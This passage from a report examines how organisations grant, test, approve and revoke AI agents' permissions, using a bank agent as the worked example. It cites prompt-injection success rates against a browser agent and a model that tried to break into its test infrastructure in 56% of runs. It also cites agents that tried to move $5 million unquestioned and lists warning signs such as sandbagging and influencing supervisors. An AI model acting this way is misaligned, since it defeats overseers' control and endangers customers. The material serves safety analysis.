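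AWS sets a separate minimum score for safety so that high scores elsewhere can't make up for a dangerous one, but its post doesn't give the minimum. The number matters because an agent with 80 for safety and 100 for everything else scores exactly 96 overall, which is enough for full access unless the minimum is above 80. An agent with 70 for efficiency and 100 for everything else, including safety, scores 95.5 and has to wait.

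The window is also too short for serious actions. Even if holding the score for a full window means that about 100 actions count, an agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has a 90% chance of completing them without a failure. The 50 actions in a window may also include no serious ones. Counting only case notes, refunds and wires at the bank's usual volumes, about 64% of windows would contain no wire.

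AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template and reports no results from using them. A bank that adopted the design would do better to keep a separate score for each class of action.

### Skills, human authorisation and proof of work

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) proposes a framework that treats each of an agent's skills separately. The agent first observes. For each skill, it then moves through three levels: drafting in a sandbox, drafting work that a person approves before it takes effect, and working independently under monitoring. The bank agent could write case notes by itself while an employee still approved its wire transfers.

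After the first level, promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct:

- The rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It must be below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must pass.
- A person must authorise the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose employees correct 8, 6, 4 and then 2 of the agent's drafts in four successive windows of 50 refund drafts each. The correction rate has fallen from 16% to 4%, so with a limit of 5% the agent qualifies if a supervisor agrees. But taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate couldn't fall.

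Weber and Taneja acknowledge that careless reviewers could also produce a falling correction rate, and they recommend planting errors from time to time. Requiring a supervisor's consent doesn't solve the problem if the supervisor relies on the same misleading rate.

The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and one language model graded another's answers. Preparing the system with an expert's methods raised the average quality score from 0.717 to 0.957. The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rule identifies agents ready for more autonomy.

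Khan and K S (October 2026) propose in *Soei* that a coding agent's permissions should depend on proof that the work is finished. Their system, Soei, records what the agent did separately from what it claims to have done.

| Level | What the agent may do | Some of the evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with approval | A record of which edits succeeded |
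| L2 | Hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim checked or marked as unchecked, and no leaked credentials |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A trace of every handover, and a high share of completion claims backed by checks |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within policy | A signed record of where each change came from, tests with known answers, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

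Khan and K S measured how far ordinary work is from these standards in 45 sessions by one developer using one coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code had no logged check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1–35.7%). The developer may have tested some of that code by hand, which the logs wouldn't record. Of 322 items that the agent marked as completed after an edit, 42.2% had a logged check between the edit and the marking, compared with a proposed target of at least 95% for L3.

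These results support requiring proof, but they don't show that the gates work, because Khan and K S haven't used them to grant or withdraw permissions. Their prototype also detects only whether a check took place, so it counts a failed test as proof. The system currently supports L1, according to their roadmap.

### Losing permissions

All three rules allow demotion without a person's decision. Treating demotion differently from promotion makes sense because a needless demotion creates some extra work, while a needless promotion could lose a customer's money. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which concerns updates to robots and similar systems, distinguishes between removing a faulty version at once, returning it to shadow mode or a sandbox, and restricting it to less risky settings. The bank could similarly revoke the agent's permission to make wire transfers but leave its access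 to case notes.

AWS demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below the minimum or the system detects a prompt injection. A misdirected wire transfer might not meet either condition, because the agent would be using a permitted tool for a permitted purpose. If accuracy is the share of correct actions, one wrong transfer in 50 lowers the accuracy score by two points and the total score by half a point. A T4 agent at 98 would drop to 97.5 and keep full access.

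Late discovery makes this worse, because at the bank's full volumes the agent fills a 50-action window in under two hours, while a customer may take weeks to report a missing payment. The bank should add a rule that suspends the wire permission after a single confirmed misdirected wire, whatever the current score. AWS's design can help find some faults sooner because it adds artificial cases with known answers to live traffic and checks which tools the agent calls. Operators can also block every tool, typically within seconds.

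An agent can be demoted without having made a mistake. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run IT services, recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if the data it relies on changes, and keeping it there until new shadow and canary results justify promoting it again.

### Does a good record carry over to irreversible actions?

An agent that has only written case notes, even 20,000 good ones, has never had to decide whether an invoice is fraudulent. Its record is therefore little evidence of how it would handle wire transfers, and a rule that lets it earn permission to make them by writing case notes uses the wrong evidence. AWS's lowest tier has this problem because an agent that can only read and list there can earn permission to write.

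An experiment with shopping agents supports the objection. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gave models standing instructions at five levels, from cautious to permissive, and measured how often they held back when they had weak grounds for a purchase. At the cautious levels, every model held back almost every time. From the most cautious level to the most permissive, the rate fell from 100% to 60% for fashion and from 98% to 59% for hotels. At the permissive end, GPT-5.5 still held back nearly every time while some smaller models almost never did, a difference that testing only under cautious instructions would not have revealed.

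Research on agents that run networks and IT systems has a similar gap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or act on their own.

One reply is to simulate the irreversible action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In it, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account without questioning the amount, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A record of writing good case notes, however long, would not have revealed this behavior. Of the replies, only simulation can supply thousands of cases quickly, but the reliability of its results depends on how closely the test resembles real payments.

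Delaying execution gives the bank time to cancel a wire, much as Railway's 48-hour delay gave time to cancel the deletion of storage. Because the agent is making a real decision about a real customer, its behavior is better evidence than its behavior in a simulation. But the delay helps only if someone checks the wire before it goes out. For example, if the bank holds each wire for a day and asks the customer to confirm the payee, it may catch a wire to the wrong account in time.

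A low cap also produces evidence about real wires. Under the earlier loss budget, raising the cap from $500 to $2,000 increases the number of clean cases needed from about 300 to about 1,200, which is six months of live wires at full volume. However, small payments may not attract the same attacks as large ones, and a fraudster who finds a weakness at $500 may wait until the cap is higher to exploit it.

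If employees approve the agent's first uses of a permission, they can judge how it handles that action. But approving 50 wires without correcting any rules out only a failure rate above about 6%, even if the employees read every one carefully. The shopping experiment also suggests that an agent given a cautious instruction during this period may behave differently once the bank tells it to act freely. The bank should therefore keep the instructions the same and remove only the approval requirement.

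Together, these measures answer much of the objection, because they test the agent on wire transfers instead of extrapolating from its performance on case notes. A good record with reversible actions can justify a trial with irreversible ones, but not the permission itself.

Some organisations don't let their agents take the riskiest actions at all. IMDA's framework describes Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and doesn't act on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. Dayos will reconsider some of these once it has validated better safeguards.

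Dayos calls the 60% of tickets it automates fully reversible and audits a sample every two weeks. But these tickets include password resets and access requests, and an impostor who obtained a password could copy data long before the next audit. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate, so its experience doesn't show whether these tickets belong in the lowest tier.

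### The rollout of a browser agent

Anthropic's browser agent is one of the better-documented staged releases. It began in August 2025 with 1,000 Max plan subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. The agent couldn't visit financial sites, and it asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. In tests with 123 attacks, planted instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The programmer Simon Willison called the second figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". Both figures came from an experimental mode that required less human approval than the default, so Anthropic was testing more autonomy than it gave most users.

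In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It cited improved defences as a reason, reporting that a new automated attacker had a 1.4% success rate against its Opus 4.5 model. On 26 August 2026 it made the extension generally available on every paid plan and let the agent act without the user approving each step, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The extension uses the same automated review as Claude Code's auto mode. The agent still asks before making a purchase or sharing personal information, according to Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs and keep working*.

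By then the newest models had scored 0% on Anthropic's original test, so the company replaced it with attacks by professional testers. Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, let through 16.7% of the new attacks. The tests differ in several ways, and the testers wrote the new attacks later, so the earlier figure of 1.4% wasn't necessarily wrong at the time. But it poorly predicted how the same defences would hold up against stronger attackers, a serious weakness in a figure used to justify a wider release.

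The newer models, with all the current safeguards, let through between 0% and 0.3% of attacks. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026) reports that the test used 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If repeated attempts at a scenario usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to 129 cases than to 1,290. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026), Anthropic's safety guide acknowledges that the risk isn't zero and recommends avoiding sites with financial or medical information.

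Anthropic says the pilot was meant to reveal attacks and unsafe behaviour that controlled tests miss. It hasn't reported in its announcements how many attacks users encountered or how many succeeded, so the public evidence for each expansion comes from the company's tests, not from the pilot.

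## Deployment approval, official guidance and retesting after changes

Deployment approval is the decision to let an agent operate with a stated set of permissions. Before the bank's customer-service agent goes live, and each time it gets more permissions, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough to approve it. An employee who approves a single wire can check the account number, but whoever approves the deployment has to judge thousands of future actions from test records.

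### Who decides, and on what record

The agent's owner, who runs the complaints team, benefits from the agent's success and is accountable for its failures. The security team knows what the agent's credentials can reach, and the risk team judges whether the bank can accept the losses that remain. An independent reviewer can test the agent and report on it, but shouldn't give the final approval, because they would then have a reason to defend that decision at the next review.

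The World Economic Forum divides the work in a similar way. It wants a named person to set the agent's job, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise its most serious actions and approve later changes. It lets each organisation decide who signs off at each tier. The table shows one untested way to match these roles to the four tiers used earlier for choosing tests.

| Tier | Who approves | What they should see first |
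|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | The agent's owner | A check that the credentials match the listed actions |
| 2 | The owner and an engineer from another team | A successful rollback |
| 3 | The owner, security and the risk team | Tests by staff outside the owning team, with all open problems |
| 4 (highest) | The same three and a senior executive | An independent assessor's report and a rehearsal of the irreversible action |

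When several people sign an approval, each may assume that another has checked the details. The bank can reduce this risk by having each person sign for something specific. The security team would confirm that the live credentials allow only the listed actions, the risk team would confirm that the bank can bear the worst plausible loss, and the owner would confirm that employees are ready to take over.

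The Agent Reliability Profile is an example of a good record. Hsu and colleagues want it to identify the exact model version, tools, credentials and owner, and to list open findings, exceptions and accepted risks. Each piece of underlying evidence gets a digital fingerprint, so nobody can replace a bad result unnoticed. The agent's credential can also refer to its Profile, so a payment system can check that the agent requesting a wire transfer is the one the bank approved.

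### The World Economic Forum's process from start to finish

The World Economic Forum calls its own record the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). It covers one deployment in one workflow, so a bank that uses the same agent for complaints and for lending needs two. The record has seven sections, shown here with invented entries for the bank agent:

| Section | What it records | Bank agent |
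|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Job, limits and owner | Resolves fee complaints, passes on suspected fraud |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Retail customers in one country |
| C. Authority | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | May write case notes, needs approval for wires, can't edit payees |
| D. Controls | How software enforces each limit | The payment system rejects unapproved wires |
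| E. Evidence | Tests, pass marks and conditions for more authority | No misdirected wire in the required number of runs |
| F. Monitoring | Logs, incidents and changes | An alert for repeated refunds to one account |
| G. Sign-offs | Approvals, review dates and triggers for a new approval | Owner, security, risk team and executive |

Before starting an ACAP, the organisation should ask whether it needs an agent. The test is whether people can define success without specifying every step. If the bank always refunds a late fee under the same three conditions, ordinary software can issue the refunds more predictably. The organisation should also write down the benefit it expects, so it can later compare the benefit with the cost of governing the agent.

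In the first phase, design and assessment, the team completes sections A to C and plans the controls and tests for D and E. It designs the system before setting the risk tier, because the same model can pose very different risks depending on its tools, memory and approval points. A technical control must enforce every limit on the agent's authority, and no critical limit may depend solely on another AI system monitoring the agent. Under this rule, the bank could not rely on automated review alone for its wires. The phase ends when the deployment owner and the person accountable for the risk approve the draft.

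In the second phase, engineers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox that prevents irreversible actions. The tests cover missing information, broken tools, attacks and possible deception by the agent during evaluation. Employees must also show in rehearsals that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and return the work to people without delay. The organisation names an on-call operations owner and decides beforehand what happens if that person and the risk owner disagree. The agent goes live only when its controls work, its results meet the pass marks, monitoring is running and the required people have signed off.

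The third phase lasts as long as the agent does. The organisation reruns the original tests at set intervals, investigates incidents and near misses, and records each material change as a new version of the ACAP. An agent needs immediate containment if it shows certain warning signs, such as collecting credentials, trying to influence what its supervisors see or deliberately underperforming in evaluations. Giving the agent more authority requires new test results and new signatures. When the organisation retires the agent, it revokes the credentials and hands the remaining work to a person or another system.

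This is one of the most complete published descriptions of an approval process, but it sets no pass marks. A bank could fill in every section and still test inadequately, because it could set a weak threshold in section E. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners. It says the framework is intended to speed up deployment and reduce risk, but gives no measurements of either.

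### Which changes cancel the evidence

An approval covers the agent that people tested, and almost every part of that agent can change. Hsu and colleagues attach an invalidation list to each Profile, in a form that software can read. It separates changes that cancel the Profile from those that need a partial retest and those that are cosmetic. They say the following changes ordinarily cancel it:

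- work in a new domain
- a class of action with greater consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- new access
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model, or to the software around it, that can alter the behaviour tested

They give no similar list for partial retests, and count the dividing line among their open research questions. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, a page of advice for the company's cloud customers, fills some of the gap with three classes of change:

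- **Low risk:** minor changes to the wording of a prompt or to logging settings. Automated tests are enough.
- **Medium risk:** a new tool integration, a restructured prompt or adjusted model parameters. A colleague also reviews the change.
- **High risk:** more autonomy, a new category of tool, a different model or altered guardrails. Several people must approve, including the technical lead and the business owner.

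The automated tests always run first, so a change that fails them takes up nobody's time.

These classes are based only on the type of change, regardless of which agent is being changed. A new model in a tool that looks up opening hours is therefore high-risk, while a new tool integration for the wire agent may need only one colleague's review. A bank should consider both the class of change and the agent's tier.

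Some changes in the lowest class can also matter a great deal. The Profile of the coding agent described earlier depends on complete logs, so a logging change that stopped recording some tool calls would remove one of its controls. A few words in a prompt can also change behaviour. In the shopping experiment, cautious and permissive instructions produced very different purchases. AWS limits its lowest class to edits that can't materially alter behaviour, but a team may not know whether an edit qualifies until it has run the tests.

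Applied to the bank agent, the two schemes suggest something like this:

| Change | Effect on the evidence | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Cancels what the bank knows about the agent's behaviour | All tests that run the agent |
| Foreign wires, after only domestic ones | Cancels the approval for wires | Wire tests with foreign cases, and the rehearsal |
| No employee approval for wires | Cancels the approval for wires | The wire tests, with a stricter pass mark |
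| New read-only tool for fee policies | Partial | Permission checks, hidden instructions, combinations with other tools |
| Reworded greeting | Probably none | The automated tests, as a precaution |
| New colours on a staff dashboard | None, unless the approval screen changes | Nothing |

Evidence also goes out of date even when nobody changes the agent. Fraudsters try new methods, customers ask different questions and employees get used to approving requests. Both worked examples in Hsu and colleagues' draft, the coding agent and the agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, therefore expire after a month at the latest.

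Some kinds of evidence take longer than a month to collect. The bank can repeat its simulated wires within a day, but planting enough errors to measure how often its employees notice them could take a year. It would have to keep using older results as long as the staff, the screen and the workload stayed much the same.

Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, in which the Profile lapses automatically every few days or weeks unless someone reasserts or revalidates it on fresh information. Unlike revalidation, reassertion may not produce new evidence, and the expiry date offers no protection if the owner can renew the Profile by clicking a button.

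### When the vendor replaces the model

Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose agent handles payment exceptions. The agent can read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but it can't move money. When the vendor ships a new model version, the change matches an entry on the invalidation list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

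The decision is harder for the customer-service agent, which sends 200 wires a month. Suppose its vendor announces that it will retire the current model in four weeks. Replacing the model is a major change under both the Profile and the AWS classes. The World Economic Forum is less definite: it lists model swaps among possible improvements and asks for a new approval if they affect the agent's practical mandate. But it also asks for test results tied to a specific configuration, and the new model doesn't have any yet.

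The bank doesn't need to start from nothing, because some of its evidence never depended on the model:

| Existing evidence | After the new model arrives |
|---|---|
| The credentials allow only the listed actions | Still valid |
| The payment system enforces its limits | Still valid |
| The agent completes tasks and resists hidden instructions | Repeat |
| The agent copes with tool failures and stops safely | Repeat |
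| Employees catch 90% of planted errors | Check again, since the new model may make subtler mistakes |
| The agent did well in its canary release | Applies only to the old model |

The team will probably begin with a short set of standard cases and compare the two models. Suppose the new model misdirects 0.5% of wires, which is 20 times the tolerable rate. The chance that it passes 300 cases without a failure is

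0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

A short comparison can give the bank enough evidence to reject a bad model, but not enough to approve a good one. For wires without a low cap, the bank still needs the 12,000 clean runs calculated earlier. Meanwhile, it can run the new model in shadow mode beside the old one and examine every case where they disagree.

If testing takes longer than four weeks, the bank can have employees send the wires while the agent keeps writing case notes. Two weeks of this means about 100 wires. At ten minutes each and $50 an hour, the work costs a little over $800. If a misdirected wire costs $20,000, the break-even failure rate is

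$833 / (100 × $20,000) ≈ 0.04%

The bank should pause the wires unless testing gives it good reason to believe that the new model fails less often than this. With wires capped at $500, the break-even rate rises to about 1.7%, and a short test may be enough to justify continuing. The cap therefore reduces retesting after model changes as well as the original testing.

Keeping the old model during retesting can be risky. If criminals are already using an attack that the new version resists, the bank stays exposed until it switches. In that case, it can install the new model immediately with fewer permissions and restore them as test results come in.

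All this assumes that the bank knows about the change. If the vendor updates a model without changing its name, the bank could keep relying on an approval for a model it no longer uses. The bank can write a requirement for notice of updates into the contract, record the model version used for each action and run a few test cases with known answers every day. The daily cases would reveal only large changes in behaviour, so the notice requirement matters more.

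### Thousands of agents on one platform

Large companies increasingly let employees build agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues report that Stripe connects a single agent service to more than 1,000 skills and tools and lets its teams continuously create and modify their own agents. They also report that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms.

Approving agents individually becomes impractical at this scale. If a company had 5,000 agents and spent two hours reviewing each one, one round would take 10,000 hours, or about six people's work for a year. Renewing the approvals by hand every month would take around 70 people.

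Hsu and colleagues' separate Profile for the platform, the Platform Baseline Profile, lets a company test the shared ceiling thoroughly and each agent more lightly. To qualify, a platform needs six properties:

- a software limit on autonomy, with a defined gate for any exception
- a closed list of approved tools and skills, with standards for admission
- a permanent record of the permissions that each session received
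- technical separation of data, so that one session can't read another's
- version control for the platform's components
- a map of which agents depend on which component

An independent assessor could then verify the platform once. Each agent's own Profile could stay at the lowest assurance level, and the company would test an agent further only if its risk justified it. The bank could then automatically approve a new agent that summarises policies. An agent that sends wire transfers would still need its own tests, because the platform's Profile covers only containment.

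A good map of dependencies limits the disruption a change causes. When a currency converter is updated, for example, the company can suspend only the agents that use it, instead of suspending every agent or guessing which ones are affected.

A fault in the platform can affect all the agents at once. Hsu and colleagues give the examples of a compromised tool in the shared catalogue and a credential template that grants too much access. If the template permitted deletion, 5,000 agents would lose their approval on the same day, and managers would be under great pressure to keep them running anyway. The company should make sure in advance that it can disable one class of action across the whole platform. It could then block deletion everywhere while the agents continued to read and draft.

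The World Economic Forum adds a rule for agents that call each other. The agent that receives a task may do only what both its own permissions and those of the calling agent allow. If a policy assistant with no access to payments asks the wire agent to send money, the wire agent must refuse. Without this rule, an agent approved with little scrutiny could use the permissions of a heavily tested one. The World Economic Forum warns that individually certified agents can still breach policy collectively, so it wants organisations to authorise collaborating agents as one system.

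The platform approach also depends on employees building their agents on the platform. An agent someone builds for personal use may spread to a whole department. The World Economic Forum recommends bringing such an agent into the formal process once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions.

### What cyber-security agencies and Singapore ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint advice from six agencies in the "Five Eyes" intelligence partner countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It is the most cautious of the official documents on agents discussed here. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations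 consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

For deployment, they advise adding access and autonomy in phases, and reducing both after failures. A person should approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. System designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since an agent could exempt itself. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person reviews them.

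One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios shows why approving an agent once, at deployment, isn't enough. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs record every action under the agent's identity and so look normal. Although the scenario is invented, each step resembles a known weakness in ordinary IT systems. The agencies recommend checking authorisation for every request while the agent runs.

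Taken literally, the advice would rule out the bank's customer-service agent even if it could not make wire transfers, because customers' accounts are sensitive. But the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, so they seem to expect that some organisations will use agents for more than they recommend. The document is general guidance and has no legal force of its own.

Singapore is more permissive towards agents that can take consequential actions. The framework from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, is now at version 1.5. The January version asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and access to outside systems at the planning stage. Before deployment, they should test whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. They should require a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly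 audit whether these approvals still work. They should then introduce the agent gradually and monitor it continuously.

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it concentrates approval on selected checkpoints. Under its framework, the bank could let its agent prepare wires as long as an employee approved them. IMDA also wants organisations to tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what remains the user's responsibility. According to Conventus Law, the voluntary framework applies to organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them.

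On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework developed with banks and financial-technology companies. SAFR addresses the moment when an agent acts. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is intended for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trades or approving credit.

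Before each action, the institution's software checks the agent's identity and delegated authority, along with the institution's controls and risk thresholds. Depending on the result, it can send the action to a person for review. It records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. If the bank linked these checks to its deployment approvals, a wire request would fail once the approval had lapsed, even if nobody had revoked the credential. Hsu and colleagues see approvals and runtime checks as parts of one mechanism, because the checks enforce the limits stated in the approval.

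SAFR is only a proposal for now. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and it doesn't indicate what MAS will do next, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

### European law and US bank guidance

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. According to Hsu and colleagues, it requires uses to be classified by risk and imposes duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and robustness. In their view, this approach does not measure how reliable a particular deployed agent is, and the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy.

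A law of this kind can cover harms that a list of actions would miss, such as unfair treatment of loan applicants by an agent that only makes recommendations. But if the law treated lending as high-risk and payments as ordinary, an agent that recommended loan decisions would face stricter duties than one that could empty an account. A bank subject to such a law needs both classifications and should use the stricter one to set how much it tests. Much of the evidence gathered for one can also be used for the other. The World Economic Forum, for example, suggests that parts of an ACAP can document compliance with the human-oversight requirements in Article 14 of the Act.

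US bank regulators left agents out of their April guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models the guidance covers. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) adds that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law.

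The exclusion does not exempt agents from oversight. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk management and governance duties still apply to agents. A US bank that let an untested agent send wires could therefore still get into trouble with its supervisor, but the guidance doesn't specify how much testing would have been enough. Its advice on conventional credit-scoring models is more specific.

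The regulators have said they will ask banks and others for information about generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described this request as still planned as of 9 July, and Hsu and colleagues' September draft treats the exclusion as current. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion gives banks flexibility but leaves a gap in guidance, and that a serious incident could lead regulators to respond with crude rules that also block useful agents. They have an interest in this argument because they are proposing a framework to fill the gap, but the worry is reasonable.

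### Delay, paperwork and understated tiers

AWS warns that heavy approval processes slow routine work and that teams bypass them in emergencies. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, AWS advises approving a low-risk change automatically and sending a riskier one to a backup reviewer. For emergencies, the bank can let any on-call employee revoke a permission immediately but require the usual signatures to restore it.

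None of these frameworks provides evidence that its approval process prevents incidents or figures for what it costs. Hsu and colleagues plan to measure the effort in pilots and would stop if Profiles proved expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions. The case for approval rests mainly on failures that a simple check could have caught, such as the PocketOS token that allowed far more than its owner knew.

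A subtler danger is that documents replace tests. The first phase of the World Economic Forum's process can produce nothing but documents, and a team under pressure may treat the first gate as the real decision. The lowest level of the Profile doesn't involve running the agent either. It is useful as an inventory, but a board that receives 5,000 signed Profiles may think somebody has tested 5,000 agents. Hsu and colleagues try to prevent this by labelling such Profiles as self-reported.

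A bank can check whether its approval process has become a formality by looking at what its reviews have changed. If a year of reviews never led to a refusal, a narrower permission or a repaired control, either the agents had no problems or the reviewers didn't look closely. To find out which, the bank could submit an application for a fictitious agent whose credentials allow more than its description states, which the signatories should not approve if the process works.

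Teams can also avoid scrutiny by declaring a low tier. The owner of the wire agent might say it "supports payment staff" and leave out that it can release wires. Spot checks alone are a weak deterrent. If the bank audited a random 10% of its low-tier agents every quarter, a misclassified agent would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of going unnoticed for a year. Software that compares every agent's declared actions with its credentials would catch this particular omission on the first day.

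The comparison wouldn't catch a team that understated the harm an action could do, so someone outside the team still has to judge the consequences. The bank can also make it easier for teams to be honest by helping them remove permissions they don't need. For example, if the complaints team gives up its agent's permission to make wire transfers, it gets approval sooner because the agent can do less damage.

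## How AI developers restrict their strongest agents, and where this failed

A company that builds AI models has to run each new model before it knows what the model can do, and it often switches off the usual safeguards to find out. It therefore faces the same questions about permissions and testing as the bank, but earlier, with less evidence and sometimes with a more dangerous agent.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

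Large developers have published frameworks that tie tests and safeguards to the harm a model could do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares several of these frameworks. Under the frameworks, developers should test a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and after release, and should halt if their safeguards can't manage the risk.

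The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require.

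A model reaches Critical for cyber-security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High but couldn't rule out Critical for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model to get that rating.

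A model keeps its rating under these thresholds whatever it has access to, so they aren't privilege tiers. The ratings affect permissions indirectly, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability usually limits who can use it and where.

The thresholds also left a gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had only reached High, so the rule about safeguards during development, as worded, didn't cover its cyber-security skills, yet it was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies mainly to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

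### Which restrictions work like privilege tiers

OpenAI has since added restrictions that depend more directly on what a model may do:

| Restriction | What it depends on | Does it work like a privilege tier? |
|---|---|---|
| High and Critical ratings | The model's abilities | No, because the rating ignores the model's access |
| Advanced cyber functions for selected users | Who is asking | Partly, because the same model may do more for some people |
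| Separate reviews for research, internal use and release | The systems and people the model can reach | Mostly, but with only three broad steps |
| No live internet access during training | A permitted action | Yes |
| A pause on tool use | All actions through tools | Yes, in the form of a temporary demotion |
| Monitoring that can stop a task | What the model is doing at the moment | No, because it supervises permissions the model already has |

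The three-step review comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). In the research stage, the model runs only in sandboxes. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally it goes to outside customers. The model needs a safety review before each move. Early on, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

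This is a staged deployment that begins before the product exists. But "internal use" can mean summarising a document or changing the company's production code, which would be at opposite ends of an action list. A developer that used only these three steps would have the problem of applying a single standard to every action within each step.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI designed Astra's restrictions to address two risks. Someone might use the model to attack a protected system, or the model might take an unauthorised action unprompted.

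To reduce the first risk, OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber-security functions to a small group of testers and then to users of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a version that refuses such work, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky would get one that refuses more. The user's identity therefore determines which functions are available, as a credential does for the bank agent.

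A payment system, however, enforces its limits by blocking the wire, while part of Astra's restriction depends on the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model out of its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate would be unacceptable in a payment system blocking forbidden wires. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI chose difficult requests and also uses separate classifiers to catch misuse, but it shows why refusals alone can't define a tier.

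For the second risk, classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions, and stop a task that looks unauthorised. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops without that option. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned false alarms could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to cyber-security. A bank that built its agent on Astra would have to test what a task leaves behind when it is stopped partway through.

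OpenAI also tested how the two models behave when a task is nearly impossible and a tempting shortcut is available. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding test infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a reviewer model's denial of one of its actions.

The difference between 56% and zero is large enough to suggest a real improvement. It is harder to judge how rare the behaviour has become, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't state the number of runs. With 50 independent runs, for example, zero attempts would rule out only rates above about 6%. OpenAI also built the test around an incident it already understood, so a good result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

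Anthropic similarly released one model with two levels of safeguards, under the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In both cases the tier depends on the model, safeguards and user together, so a bank can't infer an agent's permissions from the name of the underlying model.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

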